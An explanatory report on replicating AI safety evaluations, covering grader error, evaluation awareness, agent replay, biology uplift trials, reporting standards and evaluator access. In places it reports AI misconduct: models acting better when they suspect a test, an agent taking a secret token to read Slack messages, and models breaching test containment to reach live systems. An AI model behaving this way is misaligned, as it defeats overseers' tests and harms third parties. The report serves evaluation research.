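Suppose 1% of conversations concern computer security, and an evaluator replays 50,000 of those and 50,000 others, finding 25 harmful replies in the security group and one in the rest. The weighted rate is $0.01\times 25/50{,}000+0.99\times 1/50{,}000$, or about 2.5 per 100,000. The unweighted rate, 26 per 100,000, would be about ten times too high. But four fifths of the weighted estimate comes from the one harmful reply outside the security group, so the evaluator still needs a large sample of ordinary conversations.

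When the evaluator finds nothing, the estimate is zero but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no event in $n$ independent replies is about $e^{-nr}$. This falls to 5% when $nr$ is about 3, so the 95% upper limit is

$$r_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the limit is 3 in 100,000. A count of zero also makes the ratio error infinite. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues add half an event to every count and one to every sample size, so zero events in 100,000 replies becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

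The 3/n limit holds only if the grader catches every event. If it catches only a share $s$ of them (its sensitivity), the limit rises to $3/(ns)$. On 21 real coding transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severely misaligned, its monitor flagged the problem as severe 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69% of the time, which would raise the limit to $4.3/n$.

False alarms are usually a bigger problem for rare events. Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it correctly clears 99.9% of harmless replies (invented figures). With $c$ as the specificity, the grader flags a share

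$$q=s\,r+(1-c)(1-r)=0.00009+0.00100=0.00109$$

The raw rate is about eleven times the true rate. Out of 100,000 replies, the grader flags about 109, of which 9 are harmful.

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat r=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}=\frac{0.00109-0.001}{0.899}\approx 0.0001$$

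The correction recovers the true rate here, but when events are rare, a small error in the specificity can change the estimate greatly. An evaluator who believes the specificity is 99.91% instead of 99.90% would get double the true rate, and one who believes it is 99.89% would get a negative rate. Measuring the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 400,000 harmless replies with reliable labels.

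For rare events, it is better to have people read all 109 flagged replies. They would find the 9 harmful ones, and dividing 9 by the sensitivity gives the true rate of 10 in 100,000. This method doesn't require knowing the specificity, but it assumes that the readers are right and that the sensitivity is accurate. Planted examples can help estimate the sensitivity, as they can for human auditors.

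The validation of Deployment Simulation doesn't remove grader error, because the same grader is used to measure both the forecast and the outcome. In the invented case, both could be eleven times too high and the ratio error would still be 1. A constant rate of false alarms also hides real changes. If the true rate doubled to 2 in 10,000, the flagged rate would rise by only 8%, so even a forecast of no change would look excellent. The published ratio errors therefore show how well the method predicts the grader's flags, which may differ from how well it predicts harm.

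### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can bias every artificial test in the same direction. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate $m_A$ when it thinks it is in a test and $m_U$ otherwise, and that it suspects a test in a share $a_T$ of test cases and $a_D$ of real ones. If nothing else differs, the bias is

$$(a_T-a_D)(m_A-m_U)$$

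Suppose a model shows a behavior in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% otherwise, and that it is suspicious in 60% of test cases and 10% of real ones. The test would measure a rate of 5.2%, while the rate in use would be 9.2%. The bias is $0.5\times(-8)=-4$ percentage points.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested has grown quickly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on measurements from 2025, Hobbhahn reports that Apollo first noticed spontaneous remarks about being tested in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which made them in 1–2% of cases. During one training run of an experimental OpenAI model, the share rose from 2% to 20.6%. When Apollo tested Astra in 2026, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Astra rarely misbehaved in those tests, but Apollo doesn't regard this as substantial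 evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside the model, using tools that read its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this method found signs that awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that difference, $m_A-m_U$, a reader can't correct the score.

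A few experiments measure that difference. Apollo and OpenAI found that a model's covert misbehaviour increased when they deleted remarks about testing from its reasoning and decreased when they inserted such remarks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these rates come from a single artificial task.

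Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with roughly matching cases from real Codex use. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

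Hsu and Arnesen attribute the result to models often guessing wrongly what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they inferred that they were supposed to respect warnings, compared with 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. The cases that led to wrong guesses may have been harder for other reasons, but evaluators can't assume that awareness of being tested always improves a model's score.

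Discarding the samples in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. As Hobbhahn says, if 20% of samples show awareness, it isn't clear how far to trust the other 80%, because the model may suspect a test without saying so.

Replay avoids most of the cues. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or a test. Separately, they searched its reasoning for two kinds of remark.

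| Measure | Real use | Replay | Artificial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The classification results exaggerate the practical difference, because the classifier relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. A model may recognise a mathematics exam and still answer it normally. The reasoning about oversight is more relevant to safety tests, and in that respect too the replay was close to real use.

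### Replaying an agent's work

A chatbot's reply usually depends only on the conversation. An agent also reads files, calls services and changes things, so its next step depends on a state of the world that no longer exists when the evaluation is re-run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems instead could cause the harm that the evaluator is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could see what the tools had returned in the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that date, look up past tool calls, and use read-only access to some network services. To check the realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge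 picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used this method before releasing Astra, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. If the flags are treated as independent events, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, but by the 3/n rule, the rate of such flags could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 tasks.

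The simulation was less convincing this time. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook it for the real session in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Other models produced the original sessions, so part of the difference between those sessions and Astra's replays may reflect Astra's tendencies instead of flaws in the simulation. OpenAI therefore gives more weight to the judge's result. However, a weaker model is a poor judge of what a stronger one will notice, and Astra mentioned an evaluation more than three times as often as Sol did.

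When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but this result can't rule out unstated awareness.

### What replay misses

Replay is poorly suited to finding rare attackers. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Attackers also adapt to each refusal, whereas a replayed user's messages are fixed and the new model writes only one reply. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they studied typical misbehaviour, not determined attacks. They also sampled only ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and a careful attacker would probably not allow this. Adversarial testing is still necessary for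 these cases.

New uses cause a different error, because they change the shares $w_x$. People ask a model for what they think it can do, so old conversations contain few of the requests that a much more capable model will attract. The worst error from changing requests was about 2.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which are similar products. It could be much larger after a release that lets ordinary users run agents for days. A replay of coding sessions also starts from an earlier model's work and regenerates only the last turn, so it misses any risky actions the new model would have taken earlier in the session.

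A longer replay would give the new model more chances to depart from the original session. The recorded tool responses would then be less useful, and the simulating model would have to invent more responses. For long agent tasks, an evaluator might do better to combine short replays with close monitoring during a limited release, and compare the rates from the two methods.

The evidence for Deployment Simulation also comes almost entirely from the company that developed it. OpenAI chose the traffic, the categories and the graders, and its own models did the grading. It did register its hypotheses in advance and report the one that failed. But the main analysis uses GPT-5.4 forecasts that the team revised in April 2026, after the model's release in March, because it had since improved its software. The team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until the day after it finalized the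 revised forecasts.

During the analysis, the team found that it had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made the new method look better in comparison with simply assuming no change. OpenAI corrected and disclosed it, but an outsider couldn't have discovered it from the published forecasts alone, because the production data are private.

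## Repeating studies of how much a model helps people

The re-runs described so far test what a system produces. When the worry is misuse, a person still has to act on that output, and a novice may fail with advice that an expert would grade as correct. A human uplift study measures the help itself. Researchers randomly give some participants a model and others only ordinary resources such as the internet, set both groups the same task, and compare how often they succeed. With $p_M$ as the success rate in the model group and $p_C$ as the rate in the control group, the usual measures are

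$$\text{risk difference}=p_M-p_C,\qquad \text{risk ratio}=\frac{p_M}{p_C}$$

If a success rate rises from 1% to 5% or from 50% to 54%, the difference is 4 percentage points in both cases, but the ratio is 5 in the first and 1.08 in the second. The difference is usually more useful than the ratio for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who might try gives the expected number of extra successes.

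### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instruction in laboratory methods.

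Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used a model.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that gap was statistically significant. But people attended or dropped out after being randomly assigned, so the result for this subgroup may partly reflect who kept attending. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests,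 so their statement that access to models improved cell culture is a little too strong.

### What nine completions can rule out

The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7 by a method suited to small counts. The interval excludes both the effect the trial was designed to detect, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the effect that forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known, and their median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems right.

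A smaller effect could easily have escaped notice. Two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, $a$ in the model group and $c$ in the control group, rather than on the group sizes $n_M$ and $n_C$:

$$\text{SE}(\ln RR)\approx\sqrt{\frac1a-\frac1{n_M}+\frac1c-\frac1{n_C}}=\sqrt{\frac14-\frac1{77}+\frac15-\frac1{76}}\approx0.65$$

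Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A repeat using the same one-sided test would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that rise.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that access to an AI model multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it estimates 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because partial pooling pulls it towards the tasks where the group with AI access did better. The trial is therefore compatible with modest help, no help or slight hindrance.

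### Regrading the trial

Rechecking the records can correct an outcome without a new run, as it can with an agent's transcripts. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND of one step in the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original coding credited 56 people in the model group with the right choice, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

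The laboratory notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Others chose an unsuitable method. By the new count, only 29 people reached the practical stage with a plan that could work, so the success rate at that stage may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. These counts cover only the model group, so they help show where people failed but don't change the estimate of uplift.

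Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. That is a reason to expect a new trial to show more uplift, but better advice helps only if novices ask for it and follow it.

### Why nobody can simply run it again

An evaluator can give a model the same task a hundred times, but repeating a trial with people requires new participants, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a novice. In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the trial measured access to a changing set of models.

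Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, all of whom had run or were running uplift studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. One expert imagined a reviewer asking for results with another model, and replied that a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run". The paper groups the difficulties under nine headings.

| Problem | What can go wrong |
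|---|---|
| Measurement | The study follows one route to harm and leaves out the others |
| Control group | AI features spread into ordinary software, so "no AI" stops being a realistic comparison |
| Recruitment | Students stand in for attackers, whose motives and resources differ |
| Skill with AI | The same person might get much more from the model after six months' practice |
| Changing model | The provider alters the model or its filters during the study, perhaps without notice |
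| Interference | Participants share tips, or people in the control group secretly use AI |
| Expectations | Participants know whether they have the model, which can change how they work |
| Documentation | Commercial or security secrecy hides how the study worked |
| Interpretation | Readers apply a result for one model and group of people to later ones |

Among the problems that experts described in interviews, Paskov and colleagues consider only changes to the model specific to language models. One expert, who was planning a cybersecurity study, saw a model start to refuse more requests while its name stayed the same, and could not get the earlier version back. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews, held in July and August 2025, may have missed problems that developers encounter in their own unpublished trials.

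METR's attempt to repeat its trial of AI coding tools had several of these problems. In the first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (95% interval +2% to +39%). METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (−38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%).

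METR considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most, so METR thinks it understated the speed-up. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have worsened this bias. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took. Shorter, more intensive trials or fixed tasks that participants can't choose might help.

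### What each kind of repeat would measure

If a second team repeated the laboratory trial with new novices but the same models, training, tasks and success criteria, the results would differ because of who took part, chance events in the laboratory, and anything the team unknowingly did differently. Even if nothing else changed, the two risk differences would be more than 5 percentage points apart about a third of the time. The second team should use the final success criteria, because Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial ended, though before they learned who was in which group. The trial can be repeated only while the providers still offer the old models.

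Training participants better changes what a trial measures. Four hours of general instruction is suitable for measuring what novices can do with a model today. But an attacker might practise for months, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the model, so a trial with weeks of coaching could produce very different results. However, people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use without better technique may not help.

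The cleanest way to measure the effect of coaching is to randomise it too. With $T$ for trained participants and $U$ for untrained ones, the effect of training on uplift is

$$(p_{M,T}-p_{C,T})-(p_{M,U}-p_{C,U})$$

The four-group comparison needs about four times as many people as a comparison of two groups to give an equally precise estimate. The trained control group matters because people who receive extra coaching may work harder or pick up laboratory skills along the way.

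A trial with a newer model has the same difficulty, since people's familiarity with AI also changes. If the older model is still available, researchers can randomise people to the old model, the new one or the internet during the same weeks. Righetti notes that adding a model is straightforward once a trial has its participants. But each group would need to be large enough to detect a difference, and the forecasters expect little change. After learning the 2025 results, they gave median forecasts for the model group of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Their original forecasts were far too high, and the new ones could be too low, particularly because many of the forecasters could see the old result when they made them.

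### Can computer tasks stand in for the laboratory?

Written tasks are much cheaper to repeat, but they produced very different results for models of the same generation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63–6.87), and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

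The cohorts were small. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 people with a scientific background and programming experience mostly did one task each under one condition. The two studies also differ in their tasks and scoring, so dividing 4.16 by 1.42 would not show how far computer tasks exaggerate uplift. But anyone using the written result to predict the laboratory result would have expected a large effect, which the laboratory study did not find.

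Progress in the laboratory can mislead in the same way. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them, yet slightly fewer of its members completed the core sequence. Partial progress is a different outcome from finishing, though it could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

To show that a cheap task can replace the laboratory, researchers would need several trials that measure both. Across trials $j$, they could fit

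$$\text{laboratory uplift}_j=\alpha+\beta\,(\text{proxy uplift}_j)+\varepsilon_j$$

and check whether the line predicts the next laboratory result. It isn't enough for the proxy to predict which participants will succeed, because a test can identify capable people without revealing how much a model helps them.

Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model between trials. He adds that this works only if developers can tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do once they have published a model's weights. The trials would also have to be larger or use easier tasks. With only nine completions per trial, chance could make two risk ratios differ by a factor of six, so estimating $\beta$ would take many such trials.

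### Pooling trials

Combining trials seems an obvious remedy for small numbers. If trial $j$ estimates an effect $\hat\theta_j$ with variance $v_j$, the usual random-effects estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_j w_j\hat\theta_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{v_j+\tau^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the between-trial variance, meaning how much the true effect differs from one trial to another. A common estimator compares the scatter of the $k$ results with what chance would produce. With $u_j=1/v_j$ and $\bar\theta$ as the average weighted by $u_j$,

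$$\hat\tau^2=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\sum_j u_j(\hat\theta_j-\bar\theta)^2-(k-1)}{\sum_j u_j-\sum_j u_j^2/\sum_j u_j}\right)$$

One other public laboratory trial could be added to the calculation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which five Los Alamos National Laboratory employees used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and another five used only the internet. Within two attempts, four of the five with the model and three of the five without it completed a standard procedure with harmless bacteria. Pooling this pilot with Active Site's trial gives opposite results on the two scales.

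| Measure | Weight of the 10-person pilot | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 70% | 1.14 | 0.56 to 2.3 |
| Risk difference | 2% | −1.0 points | −8 to +6 points |

The pilot dominates the pooled ratio because its task was easy enough for seven of ten people to finish, and the variance formula gives more weight to trials where success is common. That formula is also unreliable with five people per group. The estimated $\tau^2$ is zero on both scales, but two trials can hardly show whether effects vary between trials. Reporting the two side by side makes more sense than pooling them, because they used different tasks and models, and in the pilot an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

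Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should describe how people use a model instead of seeking statistical power, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. Close description was valuable in the re-analysis of the notebooks. But this variation is also the reason to randomise many people, since a study of ten people can't show whether the model or differences between the participants caused the result.

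Pooling can also hide a change over time. METR's three estimates for developers average almost exactly zero under the random-effects formula. The value of $\tau$ is about 0.14 on the logarithmic scale, so the true effects would typically differ from that average by around 14%. The calculation treats the groups as independent, though ten developers appear in both trials. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that AI tools make no difference to speed, when early tools may have slowed these developers down and later ones sped them up.

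## What an outside team needs to repeat an evaluation

An outside team needs new participants to repeat a laboratory trial, but to repeat a test of the model alone, it needs materials that usually belong to the developer or the first evaluator. The materials it needs depend on the type of re-run.

| Re-run | What the second team needs | Usual obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | The exact snapshot of the model, the prompts, scaffold, budgets and grader, and the first run's outcome on every task | The provider has retired the snapshot, or the tasks are secret |
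| Expert | The same materials, plus the transcripts, several weeks of access and often a version without safeguards | Security, staff time and the release date |
| Deployment conditions | The live configuration, including the system prompt, tools, filters and routing, and inputs that represent real use | Users' privacy and commercial secrecy |

An outside team needs the original outcome on every task, which is easy to overlook. The invented system passed 30% of 200 tasks in one run and 29% in the next. With the task outcomes from both runs, a team can calculate a standard error of 2.7 points for the difference. A team that has only the published 30% for the first run must treat the runs as independent, which raises the standard error to 4.6 points, and it can't calculate the gross difference rate. A list of passes and fails by task number would solve both problems and reveal almost nothing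 about the tasks.

### What a model report should state

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a model report, also called a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what these reports should state about chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
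| Threat relevance (3) | The ability tested and the threat it relates to; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; an example task with an answer |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of tasks; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how well they agreed; for a model grader, which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone compared it with people or another grader |
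| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; which safeguards were on and how hard the evaluator tried to get past them; the prompts, tools, scaffold, sampling settings and resource limits |
| Model performance (3) | Suitable summary scores, such as the mean and maximum; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human baseline, who took part, how they scored and under what conditions; without one, the reason and an alternative comparison |
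| Interpretation (5) | The conclusions and the evidence for them; what results would have changed them; a forecast of near-term performance; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion, and only information in the report itself counts. If the developer tested a different version from the one it released, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in capability. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, partly because the version without them sometimes scores lower. The extra training that removes refusals may damage other abilities, so experts who re-run the evaluation shouldn't assume that the unrestricted version will score highest.

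STREAM doesn't require task-level outcomes, although it encourages plotting the full distribution of scores. It grades only the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation could earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not make replication possible if the model version, scaffold or tasks are private.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report and 8 were fully met by at least one. Individual evaluations met fewer criteria. The best-documented evaluation in the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented one in the Gemini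 report at least partly met 5 of 19.

A sound replication can look like a failed one if the original report omits small details. The o3 report included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models look for problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An outside team following SecureBio's method would have reported a score for o3 15 points below OpenAI's, though neither had made a mistake. It would also have found that o3 outperformed o1, a difference that didn't appear in the easier version.

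The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, a much more informative baseline for judging risk. Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusions. The missing elicitation details matter most for repeating an evaluation, because a second team has to use the same elicitation. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have left details out because publishing them could help attackers or competitors.

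All three assessors had helped write STREAM, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, and they came out before STREAM, so the developers couldn't have been aiming to meet it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable assessment of 2026 system cards, so it isn't clear which gaps remain.

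### Levels of access

Good documentation is of little use to a team that can't run the right version of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
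|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; checkpoints from training; a version without refusal training; the ability to switch filters off | System prompt and tools; how the safeguards work and perform; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control of sampling; the probabilities of output tokens; the filters' responses | Settings used in deployment; how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
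| AL3 | The model's internal activity; training with custom objectives; full access to the filters | Full internal reports and transcripts; scaffold design; details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Limited access can produce both false negatives and false positives. A team that can use only the public product may mistake a refusal for inability, and may miss a rare success if its number of requests is limited. A team without enough time or context to check an alarming result may mistake a lucky run or a scoring error for a dangerous capability.

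Access to token probabilities can let an outside team measure rare answers with fewer queries. Suppose a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. A team that drew 100 samples would have about a 13% chance of never seeing that answer, but with token probabilities it could detect the risk from a single query. This works when the model answers directly, but not for an agent whose success depends on thousands of earlier steps.

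More access also creates security risks. Token probabilities can help someone work out the model's size and other details of its design. An evaluator who studies the filters learns how to get past them, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers. Teams that work for several developers could pass one company's methods to another. Access to the model's internal activity is the riskiest because it might let someone reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights.

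Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and using temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today. Their case for AL3 is more speculative because, by their account, no outside evaluator had tried that much access on a closed model.

The levels don't fit the three kinds of re-run well. An original-conditions re-run needs no access to the model's internals, but the task-level results it needs would probably come only with the full internal reports in AL3. A developer can mix levels, and could combine simple access to the model with full information about the test, which would suit this kind of re-run. None of the levels includes representative user inputs, so a team re-running a test under deployment conditions may have to use public conversations instead. None of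 them sets how long a developer should keep an old snapshot available either, although Charnock and colleagues say stable access is important for independent replication.

Outside evaluators often get less time than even AL1 allows. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra. But if the window is longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and the team may end up testing a version that is never released.

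### What developers say about outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, test the same claims by different methods, or supply missing expertise. It treats replication as a form of confirmation and says assessors more commonly repeat results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold, which is a sensible use of limited effort. A score just below a threshold will often be above it on a second run even if both runs were sound, so the developer and the assessor should agree beforehand how to combine the two scores.

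OpenAI says much less about repeating a result. It wants evaluation reports to state the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as leaked answers. It also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex. Following this advice should prevent some results that badly understate what a model can do. But if every outside team follows the developer's advice, their agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all have missed the same technique.

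Both accounts come from the side being tested, and their positions on access reflect that. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and OpenAI makes its list of reporting details subject to security and confidentiality concerns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes the opposite default for evaluators working inside a company. The developer would give them whatever they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to explain.

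### Tasks that nobody can publish

Some secrecy is justified, regardless of who asks for it. Publishing a realistic question about making a biological weapon, along with a good answer, could help someone make one. Publishing tasks also makes them less useful as tests, because the answers can leak.

A redacted example avoids most of the danger. STREAM's sample omits the pathogen and every step of the procedure but shows the form of the question, the approximate length of the answer and the question's difficulty relative to the rest. Readers can judge what kind of ability the test measures, but they can't check the answer key. Publishing a few harmless tasks in full would let them check some answers, though a small sample would be weak evidence about the rest. If a quarter of the tasks in the full set were faulty, ten tasks chosen at random would all be sound about 6% of the time, and a developer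 might not choose at random.

Sharing details privately allows a fuller check. Under STREAM, a developer can omit hazardous details from its report without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the report includes a statement from that body about them. The value of the statement depends on who makes it and what they examined. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance is weaker evidence than a statement from someone outside OpenAI who had seen both sets of results.

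An evaluator can also withhold a random part of the test from the developer. If a model does much worse on the hidden tasks than on the shared ones, the shared tasks have probably leaked or influenced the model's development. But few people can check the hidden tasks for faults.

For a full re-run, a trusted intermediary could hold the tasks and both sets of outcomes, and publish only four counts: how many tasks the system passed in both runs, in neither, in the first run only and in the second run only. These counts contain no hazardous information and are enough to calculate the gross and net difference rates, the index of inconsistency and the standard error.

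### Keeping a cyber test contained

Repeating a biology or cyber test risks leaking information, and a cyber test can also damage other people's computers. The evaluator relies on the test environment to keep the agent away from real targets. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues use the OpenAI case to argue that outsiders need to examine a developer's internal controls as well as its models.

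A team re-running an evaluation under its original conditions should leave known faults in place, except for holes in the containment. Copying the first set-up exactly also copies any such holes, so someone who didn't build the environment should check it before the agent starts. If closing a hole changes what the agent can reach, it may also change the score. The team should then run the original system again in the repaired environment, or treat the new result as a measurement under different conditions.

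A failure at one developer can also stop outside work. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after its disclosure. That was a reasonable precaution, but an outside team may have no way to check the developer's cyber scores during such a halt.

### Legal duties

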